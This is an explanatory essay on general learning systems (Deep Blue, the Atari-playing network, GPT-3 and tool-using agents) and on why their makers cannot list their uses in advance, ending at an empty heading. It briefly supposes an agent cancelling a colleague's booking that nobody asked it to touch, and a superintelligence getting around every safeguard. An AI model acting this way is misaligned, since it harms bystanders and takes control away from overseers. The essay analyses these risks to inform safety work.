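# General learning systems and the problem of unforeseen applications

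## What separates a general learning system from a task-specific one?

A task-specific (or narrow) AI system does one job or a small fixed set of jobs, such as filtering spam or playing chess. Its makers can test it on those jobs before anyone relies on it. A general learning system can learn or carry out so many tasks that nobody can list them all. Its makers therefore have to consider uses they did not have in mind, some of which may do harm.

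The phrase "general learning system" can mean either a training procedure that works on many tasks or a single trained program that performs many tasks. Four systems, the oldest from 1997 and the newest in use today, show why the argument applies differently to each.

### From a chess machine to an agent

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chess built into both its hardware and its software. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe 480 custom chips, each containing an 8-by-8 array of circuits that matched the squares of a chessboard. In its longer searches during the match, the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second. It scored positions by adding up values for roughly 8,000 features, such as a trapped knight or a rook on a file with no pawns in its way. People created or tuned most of these features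 and values by hand, and a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, did most of the work on its book of opening moves. Automatic tuning played a small part. The team raised the values for pawns sheltering the king after a software tool showed that they were too low.

None of this work was useful outside chess, which also made the machine fairly easy to examine. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team repaired weaknesses those games had exposed and tested a smaller version of the new machine in matches against two grandmasters. They could not predict the games of the rematch, and none of the preparation they had done specifically for Kasparov came up, but they knew the machine would only have to play chess.

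DeepMind, a Google-owned AI company in London, removed nearly all the game-specific knowledge. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) sought one algorithm that could develop many different skills, and tested it on 49 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Training means adjusting the numbers inside a program until its outputs improve. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, here the change in the game score. A neural network (a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) took in the screen image and estimated how much future score would follow each possible action. The program usually took the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. It stored what happened, and later moved its estimate for that action towards the sum of the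 reward it had just received and 0.99 times the best estimate for the next screen.

The program learned to play by applying this rule over millions of frames, without being told what a ball or a spaceship was. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at the side so that the ball bounced around behind the wall. It reached more than 75% of a professional human tester's score on 29 of the 49 games, but it did badly at games that need planning far ahead, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

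The team used the same learning procedure and settings for every game, having chosen the settings through an informal search on five games. But they trained a new network for each game, starting from random weights, on 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well. The project produced one general method and 49 narrow players. Two years earlier, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the same group had applied a simpler version of the method to seven games, again aiming to add no knowledge of any particular game.

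GPT-3, presented by the American company OpenAI in 2020, was a single trained program for many tasks. It is a language model, a neural network trained to predict how a piece of text continues. It has 175 billion adjustable numbers, and its training text ran to 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for that task, typically with thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the trained model unchanged and put the task into its input. They wrote an instruction, sometimes with one worked example and sometimes with as many as would fit (usually 10 to 100), and the model continued the text. Steering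 a model through what one writes to it is called prompting.

On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The last score beat models that were fine-tuned for the task and, like GPT-3, had to answer without looking anything up. The same unchanged model could also translate, do three-digit arithmetic, use newly defined words in sentences and write news articles that readers had trouble telling from human ones. It struggled with some other tests, including several of reading comprehension.

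A current agent is a model with access to tools, which are outside programs or services that the model can call. The model writes a request in a set format, and the surrounding software carries it out, perhaps by running code or opening a web page. The result is added to the model's input as text, and the model writes its next request. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit. Someone who asks an agent to compare train fares may get a search, a dozen opened pages, a short program that sorts the prices and a saved spreadsheet, without having asked for any of these steps. What an agent can do therefore depends on its tools as well as its model. For example, a model that can recommend a ticket can also buy one if it has access to a payment account.

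### The method and the model

The four systems differ most in what it takes to give them a new job and who can do it. Programs like Deep Blue cannot adapt to a new task without significant rewriting, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge said in an interview. The Atari method requires engineers, a simulator that keeps score and a long training run for each new job, while a user can give GPT-3 a new job by writing a sentence.

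A general learning method, then, lets its maker build many narrow systems. AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (2021), a chapter from a panel of researchers whom Stanford University convenes every few years, makes the same distinction about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016: the method used to build it was general, but the program could only play Go. The concern with a general method is where people will apply it. A procedure that learns from a screen and a score may also learn from other images and scores, whatever those scores reward, and once its inventors have published it, they have little control over how others use it. Still, the people who build each new application know what it is for and can test the finished system on that task, much as the Deep Blue team did.

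With a general-purpose model (a term that has since entered European law), the user decides what the system is used for. Anyone who can write a request can find a new use without a project or a budget, after the makers have finished their work and often without anyone else knowing. Brown and colleagues describe useful language tasks ranging from correcting grammar to critiquing a short story. They tested GPT-3 on a little over two dozen existing datasets and several new tasks. That was a large evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do) for its time, but it covered only a small part of what people could ask for. A general-purpose model therefore raises concerns about untested abilities and unplanned uses, both of which may come to light only after release. An agent also raises concerns about the steps it takes toward a goal.

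Fine-tuning somewhat blurs the line between general and task-specific systems. AI100 notes that a broadly trained model can reach the best available performance on a narrow task after a small amount of retraining. Someone who can retrain a general-purpose model can therefore build narrow systems from it with far less data and effort than starting from scratch. This brings back the concern about where people will apply a method.

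### Degrees of generality

GPT-3 was more general than the Atari-playing systems but less general than an agent that can also run programs, so classifying systems as either narrow or general is too coarse. Researchers have tried to measure generality, and two of their attempts have been especially influential.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for any machine, whatever its senses or hardware. An IQ score would not serve, because it only places a person relative to other people. They start from an agent in the broad sense of anything that receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions. Its universal intelligence is

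$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, and V is the total reward it can expect in the environment μ. The sum runs over E, the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the environment, and simpler environments get more weight. The result is roughly a weighted average of the agent's performance across all environments in E. Deep Blue would score close to zero, since chess is one environment among infinitely many. A single trained Atari network would do little better. The Atari learning procedure would rank higher if one treats the procedure itself as the agent and lets it learn afresh in each environment.

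Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that this makes a practical test hard to build. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, to justify their formula. The objection has some practical force, because a score dominated by simple environments might be a poor guide to how a system would behave in a complex one, such as a hospital.

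Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring performance at all, because a designer can produce skill at almost any task by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice, as Deep Blue's 8,000 features illustrate. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this as the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that went into it. On this view, generality is a matter of degree.

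The change of definition affects how the Atari experiment is judged. The program had about 38 days of play at each game and the human tester had about two hours of practice, so a program that matched the tester's score would still have been a much less efficient learner. Chollet's measure would also take into account that the tester already knew about balls and walls. GPT-3 is harder to classify. It picked up a task from a few dozen examples, but only after training on 300 billion tokens, and Brown and colleagues left open whether it was learning the task from those examples or recognising it from training.

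*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) compares definitions of artificial general intelligence. It finds that definitions based on performance risk being so loose that existing systems trivially meet them, while Chollet's approach, which he put into practice in the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, risks measuring skill at one class of abstract puzzle. The concern about looseness suggests how broad systems have become since 2021, when AI100 classed every leading AI application as narrow.

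The argument about unforeseen uses applies to any system that can do more things than its makers can list, whichever definition is better. Such a system may still be poor at many things and slow to learn new ones.

### Abilities, uses and actions

People often speak of AI systems "surprising" their makers, and the word covers several different events.

An unforeseen ability is one that a system has but its developers did not predict. Suppose a firm builds an assistant to answer customers in English, a customer writes in Welsh, and the assistant replies in good Welsh. The assistant had this ability before the customer wrote, but nobody at the firm had expected it or tested for it.

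An unforeseen use of a system is one its developers did not plan for. The ability behind it may be familiar. For example, developers may know that a writing assistant can produce a friendly paragraph but not expect a hotel owner to use it to write a hundred fake guest reviews. More testing of the model's writing would not have revealed this use, because it depends on what hotel owners choose to do with the model.

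An unforeseen action is a step an agent takes that neither its developer nor its user asked for. For example, a user tells an agent to book a meeting room for Tuesday, every room is taken, and the agent cancels a colleague's booking to free one. Both the ability (changing the calendar) and the use (booking rooms) were planned in this case.

CSER divides the dangers of more general AI into accidents and misuse. Of the cases above, the cancelled booking is an accident and the fake reviews are misuse. The Welsh reply is neither, and most unforeseen abilities are probably just as harmless or welcome. An unnoticed ability can still contribute to either danger, because developers are unlikely to guard against something they do not know their system can do.

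## Why can designers not list a general system's uses in advance?

If people will use a general system for things its makers never considered, the obvious remedy is for the makers to consider more things. They could hire more testers and write a longer list. Many writers have argued that this would not be enough, and the argument has no single author. It runs as follows:

1. Engineers show that a product is safe by fixing its purpose and operating conditions, listing the hazards, and testing the product against the list.
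2. A list of hazards is only as complete as the account of uses and conditions behind it.
3. Nobody can give a complete account of the uses of a general-purpose model before its release.
4. People will therefore use the model in ways that nobody tested.
5. Some of those uses could do serious harm before anyone can put it right.
6. So tests against a list of uses cannot show by themselves that the model is safe, and its makers have to prepare for uses they did not have in mind.

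These steps concern a general-purpose model. With a general learning method, whoever applies it still knows which job to test for.

### How a fixed purpose makes testing possible

Safety engineers have traditionally worked on machines whose uses were decided before anyone built them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, gives aircraft flight control and nuclear reactor control as examples. The engineers aim to make these systems act as intended, with minimal harm, even when some components fail.

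*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of how AI developers argue that their systems are safe, explains that engineers first decide what belongs to the system and where it will operate, and then look for hazards. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, as cited in *AI Hazard Management* (2023), narrows this to potential sources of harm that arise when a part of the vehicle malfunctions with respect to its intended design. An engineer cannot apply that definition without knowing what the design was for.

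Cars can also do harm when nothing has broken. A working camera may miss a pedestrian against a low sun. Car makers deal with such cases under the heading "safety of the intended functionality", and try to reduce the number of driving situations in which they cannot be sure the vehicle is safe. They have no complete list of those situations, since new ones arise every day. But a car's purpose stays the same, so an engineer can recognise a failure, such as hitting a pedestrian, even in a situation that nobody imagined.

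A spam filter is an easier case because it can make only two kinds of mistake, however strange a message is. It can let spam through or block a genuine message. Suppose a team collects 10,000 messages, and people label 4,000 of them as spam and 6,000 as genuine. If the filter lets through 120 of the spam messages and blocks 6 of the genuine ones, the team knows that it misses 3% of spam and loses 0.1% of genuine messages, and can decide whether that is good enough. The error rates will drift as spammers change their wording, but the team can label a new batch next month and measure them again.

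Banks can test a lending model in much the same way. *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI* (2024), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings by researchers who test such models for bias, points out that a lending model has fixed inputs and predicts one thing, such as whether an applicant will repay. It is hard to imagine anyone using it to give medical advice or rank local coffee shops. The commentary credits this clear purpose for several years of rapid progress in testing.

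### Where the list runs out

Brookings uses hiring to show how the position changes with a general-purpose model. An employer might ask the model to rate applications, much as older systems did, or to summarize interviewers' notes. Applicants may use the same model to draft their cover letters, and their former managers may use it to write references. Each use can go wrong in its own way: a rating may be biased, a summary may leave out an important remark, and a reference may praise work the applicant never did. To test for these faults, someone first has to think of the use.

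Records of real conversations help identify a general system's uses. Brookings mentions a public set of 570,000 exchanges between users and ChatGPT, and notes that early research had found people using such models for tasks that standard language tests do not include. But such records only cover uses that people have already found and were willing to reveal.

A longer list would also leave testers without a single standard of failure. The same warm paragraph about a hotel can be a good answer to a guest who wants help with a review, or part of a fraud if the owner posts it under a false name. A tester can mark a spam filter's verdict right or wrong, but cannot do the same for this paragraph without knowing how it will be used.

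*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the *International AI Safety Report*, calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. It follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that claims about the safety of software are meaningless without the context in which the software runs. This is right about a final verdict of "safe", but models are still worth examining on their own. A developer can measure how often a model invents a quotation, or whether it will explain how to make a nerve agent, and the results matter across many uses.

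Some researchers have tried to make such a list possible by specifying the context of use. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) borrows the idea of an operational design domain from automated driving, where it means the roads, weather and other conditions for which a vehicle is designed. The paper proposes that assessors define such a domain for general AI systems, map the risks of each application, and specify the role people play in it. A hospital that wants a model to summarise discharge letters could do this, and would then be in roughly the same position as a car maker. The proposal is much less useful for a public chat service, because the provider has not chosen the application and may never learn what it was.

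Analysts can also look for hazards in the process around a system. In *System Theoretic Process Analysis*, an established method, they map who or what controls each part of a process and ask how a wrong instruction or missing feedback could lead to harm. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies this method to the way people develop AI systems and build them into larger ones, and finds that it can reveal potential sources of harm in both development and operation. An analyst might notice, for instance, that nobody at a company has the job of reading users' complaints, without having to predict what the complaints will be about. Engineers can therefore find some hazards without a list of uses, though they will still miss those that come from a use nobody thought of.

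### What Deep Blue's programmers knew

Deep Blue's programmers could not list in advance the chess positions it would encounter either, but they still had good reason to trust it. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) explain why and ask whether the makers of a general system could have similar confidence. Nick Bostrom was then a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI.

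The designer of a toaster pictures a slice of bread and what the heating element will do to it. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designer's mind, so a cloth put in the slot may catch fire. The builders of a nuclear reactor do the same on a larger scale. They picture valves sticking, computers failing and the core heating up, and design the reactor so that none of these events becomes a catastrophe.

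Deep Blue's programmers could not work this way, because there are far too many chess positions for anyone to store a good move for each. If they had entered the moves they thought best, the machine would have played no better than they did, which was not well enough to beat Kasparov. To get a stronger player, they had to give up predicting its moves, such as how it would answer a particular attack on its king. They could still predict that its moves would tend to lead to positions that count as won under the rules of chess.

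A general system, unlike a chess program, is not confined to one known domain. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare it to human beings, who went to the Moon although none of their ancestors had dealt with a vacuum. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person can watch either and learn to do both. A machine with that range would have to be safe in thousands of settings, including some that neither its designers nor its users had imagined. The designers could not list the permitted acts for every setting. They would have to define good behaviour by its results, as anything that does not lead to harm to humans, and only a system that works out the consequences of its actions could follow such a rule.

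Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this leaves the engineer in an awkward position. They imagine an aircraft designer who does not know whether the plane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but promises that it is very safe. They see no other kind of guarantee for a general intelligence, and conclude that engineers must verify "what the system is trying to do", because they cannot verify safe behaviour in every setting.

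The case against checking behaviour one setting at a time is convincing, but the proposed replacement is harder to accept. In the chess example, the rules define a win exactly, and Campbell and colleagues could test their machine by playing it against grandmasters. "Not harmful to humans" has no such definition, and people disagree about many of the cases that matter.

Someone would also have to work out what the machine is aiming at. Bostrom and Yudkowsky themselves warn, in a passage about a bank's lending software, that it may be nearly impossible to understand why a complicated neural network makes its decisions. Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, and ten years after that warning the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim version of the review from the Bletchley summit, still described the techniques for explaining a model's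 outputs as severely limited. In practice, developers infer a model's aim largely from its behaviour in tests, so they still need to know whether the tests resemble later use.

Verifying that a system has good aims would help most with agents, whose unforeseen actions come from the way they pursue a goal. It would have stopped the agent from cancelling a colleague's booking, if those aims included respect for other people's plans. It would help less with misuse, because a model with harmless aims may still write the hotel owner's hundred reviews. Each request looks innocent, and the model has no information about where the text will go.

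### Finite and infinite failures

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He argues that a general system has infinitely many possible failures, and that infinitely many will remain however many its makers repair. A narrow system presents a finite space of choices, so its makers could, at least in theory, counteract every possible mistake. His example of a fully controllable system is a program that plays noughts and crosses, whose source code an engineer can verify completely.

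Designers can check a noughts-and-crosses program on every possible board, but they cannot do this for most narrow systems. A noughts-and-crosses board has nine squares, each empty or holding a nought or a cross, so there are at most 19,683 arrangements, and a laptop can check them all in moments. Deep Blue only played chess, yet nobody could have checked its reply to every position.

A general-purpose model has a finite number of possible inputs. If a model accepts up to 2,000 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of 50,000, that number has about 9,400 digits. A spam filter that reads messages of the same length in the same vocabulary has exactly as many possible inputs. But the filter can only answer "spam" or "not spam", while the model can answer with any text, which people can use for any purpose and an agent can act on. Yampolskiy is right that the general system is much harder to check,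 but this is because its answers can have such varied consequences, which a count of possible failures does not capture.

The number of ways a system can fail is also a poor guide to its risk. A system could have infinitely many ways to fail, where the most likely has a one in a million chance of happening on each use and each of the others is half as likely as the one before. Together, their chances add up to two in a million. A user would be better off with this system than with one with a single fault that appears every afternoon.

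Yampolskiy's point is strongest in security. An attacker searches for an input that works instead of trying inputs at random, so low odds of failure don't offer the reassurance they would if failures occurred by chance. Yampolskiy observes that the attacker needs only one such input while defenders have to cover them all, and that every repair may introduce new weaknesses. A general-purpose model gives an attacker more to try and more to gain than a spam filter does.

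Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. It shows that, for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no single procedure can take any program and always decide correctly whether it has that property. If safety is such a property, no universal safety checker can exist. The usual reply, which Yampolskiy quotes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that engineers can design a program they know how to check, so they do not have to judge an arbitrary one. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but doubts that the first general AI will come from people who work that way. He estimates the chance at 9% at most, starting from the roughly 1% of people at a large AI conference who attend its safety workshop.

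Conference attendance is weak evidence for a number like that. His doubt has a better basis in how companies make current models, since a large neural network's behaviour comes from training, not from a design that someone could check line by line. But the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. It does not show that any particular model is unsafe, or that evidence about it is worthless. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which proposes a set of tests for general intelligence, faces the same limit. Several of its requirements cover an unbounded range of cases, so its finite set of tests can support a claim but not prove it.

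### Three illustrations in numbers

Developers who give up on proof can still ask how much they could learn from a finite number of tests. The figures in these three calculations are invented for illustration.

The first concerns combinations. Suppose a developer has found that a model has 200 skills and has tested every one. Harm may come from using two together. Writing a persuasive letter is harmless, and so is looking up where someone works, but a person who combines them can send a convincing fake message from the victim's employer. The number of pairs is

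$$\frac{200 \times 199}{2} = 19{,}900$$

and the number of triples is

$$\frac{200 \times 199 \times 198}{6} = 1{,}313{,}400.$$

If each test took a minute and testing ran day and night, testing the pairs would take two weeks and the triples two and a half years. If the model turned out to have 400 skills, there would be four times as many pairs and about eight times as many triples.

A computer can easily run a million tests, but judging the results is slower because someone has to decide what would count as harm in each combination. A sensible tester would skip the many pointless combinations, though choosing which to skip means guessing what users will do. Skills also do not really come in countable units. The calculation shows how quickly the work outgrows the list, and it should not be taken as an estimate of how much testing a real model needs.

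The developer might instead draw test cases at random. Suppose 10,000 random tests produce no failure at all. The true failure rate p could still be above zero, and the highest rate that fits the result at the usual 95% level of confidence comes from

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}.$$

If the model failed on average 3 times in 10,000 uses, it would still get through 10,000 tests without a failure about one time in twenty. A popular model may get a billion uses, and at that rate it would fail 300,000 times. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but 10,000 clean tests are too few to rule out 300,000 failures. To rule out a failure rate above one in a billion with the same confidence, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

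All of this assumes that the tests resemble a random sample of real use. The owner of a spam filter can approximate such a sample with last week's mail, but a new general-purpose model has no real use to sample before its release. The developer can use records from an older model, but people may use the new one differently because it can do more. The inputs of people who deliberately search for failures will also not resemble a random sample.

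After release it becomes possible to estimate how much use is still unfamiliar. Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good devised a way to do this that now carries their names. Suppose the developer records 10,000 uses, sorts them into types, and finds 400 types that occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next use is of a type not yet seen is

$$\frac{\text{types seen once}}{\text{uses seen}} = \frac{400}{10{,}000} = 4\%.$$

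The estimate treats each recorded use as if it were the next to arrive. That use would look new only if no other use in the record were of its type, which is true of 400 of the 10,000 uses. A team that had found 10,000 uses and thought its list nearly complete would learn that about one use in twenty-five still falls outside it.

Whether a developer can list a general system's uses depends on how finely the developer sorts them. "Writing a letter" comes up constantly, while "writing to a landlord about damp in the bathroom" may come up once. A list based on past use may also become outdated as soon as the model can browse the web, because people may start using it differently.

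More importantly, the 4% doesn't measure harm, because the method counts types of use regardless of what they are. All 400 of the rare types might be harmless, such as limericks about different animals. A harmful use can also belong to a familiar type, as a fraudulent email belongs to "writing an email". If one new use in a thousand did serious harm, the chance that the next use would be both new and seriously harmful would be 4 in 100,000. If none did, the chance would be zero. The developer has to find the share of new uses that do serious harm in some other way.

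### Computers and electricity

The strongest objection is that people have faced this situation before. When power companies began to light cities in the 1880s, nobody could have listed the refrigerator, the electric guitar and the dialysis machine among the future uses of electricity. Nobody could have listed in advance what people would do with computers either. Both technologies did harm that their makers had not planned for, including house fires and computer viruses. Societies responded by fitting fuses, writing wiring codes, testing appliances and prosecuting people who used the technology to commit crimes, without demanding a complete list of uses. On this view, we should expect any important invention to have an open-ended list of uses, and such a list gives no special reason for alarm about AI.

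This shows that a technology can be acceptable even when its makers cannot say what people will do with it. People who think AI is different have three replies, some better than others.

A general-purpose model differs from electricity in that it supplies skill as well as power. Electricity can run a lathe, but the operator still has to know how to use it. Households also use electricity through appliances, whose makers have fixed a purpose and can test for it. Computers are a closer match, but for most of their history someone had to write a program before the machine could do a new job. A model can provide the know-how on request, so a person who wants to cause harm no longer needs training or a skilled accomplice. How much the model adds depends on the task, because models are better at some things than others, and libraries and search engines already supplied a good deal of knowledge.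 The same skill is also available to people trying to prevent harm. Where a company builds a narrow product on top of a general model, the comparison with electricity still works, because the company fills the role of the appliance maker.

Speed is a weaker point, because new models can spread much faster than electricity did but hardly faster than other modern software. Electrification took decades, so engineers and lawmakers could learn from accidents in one town before the wires reached the next. A company can offer a new model to everyone with an internet connection on the same day. Speed can also work in the public's favour, because a provider that runs the model on its own computers can correct or withdraw it just as fast. The provider loses that option once people have downloaded a copy of the model.

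The last reply is that AI systems can act. An electric socket does nothing until someone plugs something in, while an agent may take a dozen steps that its user never asked for. This applies only to systems with tools, since a model that just produces text depends on a person to do something with it. Ordinary programs act too, and some trade shares without anyone watching each order, but they follow steps that a programmer wrote down. An agent chooses its steps as it goes. Neither electricity nor the ordinary computer has a close equivalent, so the historical comparison is least reassuring for agents.

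The history also leaves open how much harm a society should accept while it learns. Many electrical safety rules followed accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments dealing with AI, which may entrench measures that do not work if they act early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Waiting is reasonable only when the first accidents are small and someone can repair the damage.

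### From unlisted to dangerous

The argument that unlisted uses are dangerous therefore needs a further premise, that some of them would do serious harm and that the people who could stop or repair it would not do so in time. A system's generality alone does not establish this. Someone who asks a model to write a eulogy for a goldfish may have found a use that no developer foresaw, but it harms nobody. A fake review does some harm, but a website can take it down.

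Even a narrow system can find a solution that its designers did not imagine. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, describes a program that two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used to design an oscillator (a circuit that produces a regular signal) on a configurable circuit board. The program instead produced a makeshift radio, which picked up a suitable signal from nearby computers. The result was harmless because a circuit on a laboratory bench could not do much. Krakovna expects the unintended consequences of a general AI to be far worse, since it would be more powerful and harder to understand. The oscillator does not prove this, but it helps to separate breadth from power, which discussions of general AI often conflate. Breadth increases the number of situations that nobody planned for, while power determines how much damage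 can follow from one of them. A system that could attempt any task, but did all of them badly, would often behave in unexpected ways but would be fairly safe.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy supplies a much stronger premise by contrasting general AI with ordinary computer security, where the victim of a hacked account can recover by getting a new password and credit card. He argues that there is no second chance when the existence of humanity is in danger, so safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs on the first attempt, and none for the next hundred years or more. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the interview down into premises, including the unstated one that nobody has ever created a complex software system and kept it free of bugs indefinitely.

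That unstated premise is surely true, but the demand for no bugs at all is doubtful. Engineers build aircraft so that a failed part does not bring the plane down. Yampolskiy's standard makes sense only if a single fault could lead to a disaster that no safeguard, backup or person would stop. He is thinking of superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, which might get around every safeguard. That assumption is at least arguable for such a system, but it is implausible for a model that drafts cover letters.

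Many possible harms are worse than a fake review but less severe than human extinction, and some of them are irreversible. A bank may be able to reverse a fraudulent payment, but no one can make a published medical record private again or recall a pathogen that has begun to spread. The argument requires only a few unlisted uses that could cause irreversible harm. The number of such uses depends on what models can do and what people do with them, so it can't be worked out from the meaning of "general" alone.

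## Do general systems gain abilities their developers did not predict?

Developers often find out what a general-purpose model can do only after they have trained it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the American AI company Anthropic, argued that developers can predict a model's average error quite precisely before training it, but not its specific abilities.

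The loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of a text. It is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. As developers add computing power, data and parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), the loss falls along a smooth curve that has held over several orders of magnitude. Researchers call this a scaling law. It lets a company estimate how much a larger model will cost and how far its loss will fall, which makes the expense easier to justify.

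Single abilities can improve much more abruptly than overall loss. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Tests of only the smaller versions would have shown almost no improvement. DeepMind's model Gopher was similar on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Every version under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a particular day. Addition makes up a tiny part of all text, so a model can get much better at it with hardly any effect on the overall loss.

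They also tested whether their models could predict reoffending, which nobody had trained them to do. They gave the models short descriptions of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each person would reoffend within two years. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a program built to make such predictions. The model showed a similar racial bias. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants 1.92 times as often as white ones. The model's ratio was 1.5 when the descriptions left out race and 2.21 when they included it. However, the model wrongly flagged a smaller share of both groups than COMPAS did.

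Ganguli and colleagues think nobody should use a language model for this purpose. They chose it to show that a questionable ability can go unnoticed until someone types in the right question. Accuracy rose gradually with model size, so a developer could have tracked the ability from one model to the next, but only after thinking to test for it.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined these jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. Performance stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then rises well above chance. Their examples include unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey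 of the subject, cites a list of 137 such abilities that Wei and colleagues compiled.

GPT-3's developers misjudged their own method on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and Brown and colleagues suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. Google later beat chance with PaLM by using a larger model, with 540 billion parameters, without making the proposed design change.

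In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps in ability came from how the tests were scored. They examined claims about BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for getting closer to the correct answer. One rule gives a point only if the answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option.

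A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent. The chance of getting the whole task right is

$$P(\text{all ten right}) = p^{10}.$$

| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of getting the whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 3% |
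| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. If p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the average score rises from 8 to 9.5 when each step earns a point, while the chance of completing the whole task rises from about 11% to about 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to the scaling law. If the loss on each token is L, the chance of getting that token right is e^(−L), so the chance of getting a ten-token answer right is e^(−10L). Halving the loss from 0.22 to 0.11 raises that chance from 11% to 33%, and halving it again raises it to about 58%.

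"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Counting the wrong tokens in each answer turned the apparent jumps into steady improvement. With many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. The paper also produced jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by using a strict enough scoring rule.

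Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They noted that exact matching can hide gradual gains, and found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores stayed flat. But they doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, because some occurred on classification tasks, which do not require long answers.

An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concluded from Schaeffer and colleagues' work that artificial general intelligence would be foreseeable. That claim is much stronger than the experiments support. The smooth curves appeared after researchers had chosen a task and found a suitable way to score it. A planner has to do both in advance, and usually cares whether the system gets the whole task right, since a bank transfer with only nine of the ten account digits correct goes to the wrong account.

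Small errors in forecasting p also lead to large errors in forecasting how many tasks the model will complete. If a developer expects p to reach 0.90 and it reaches 0.95, the model will complete 60% of its tasks instead of 35%. An ability that is close to being useful can look absent. At p = 0.50, the model completes about one task in a thousand, so it has about an 80% chance of failing every question on a 200-question test.

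### What later experiments found

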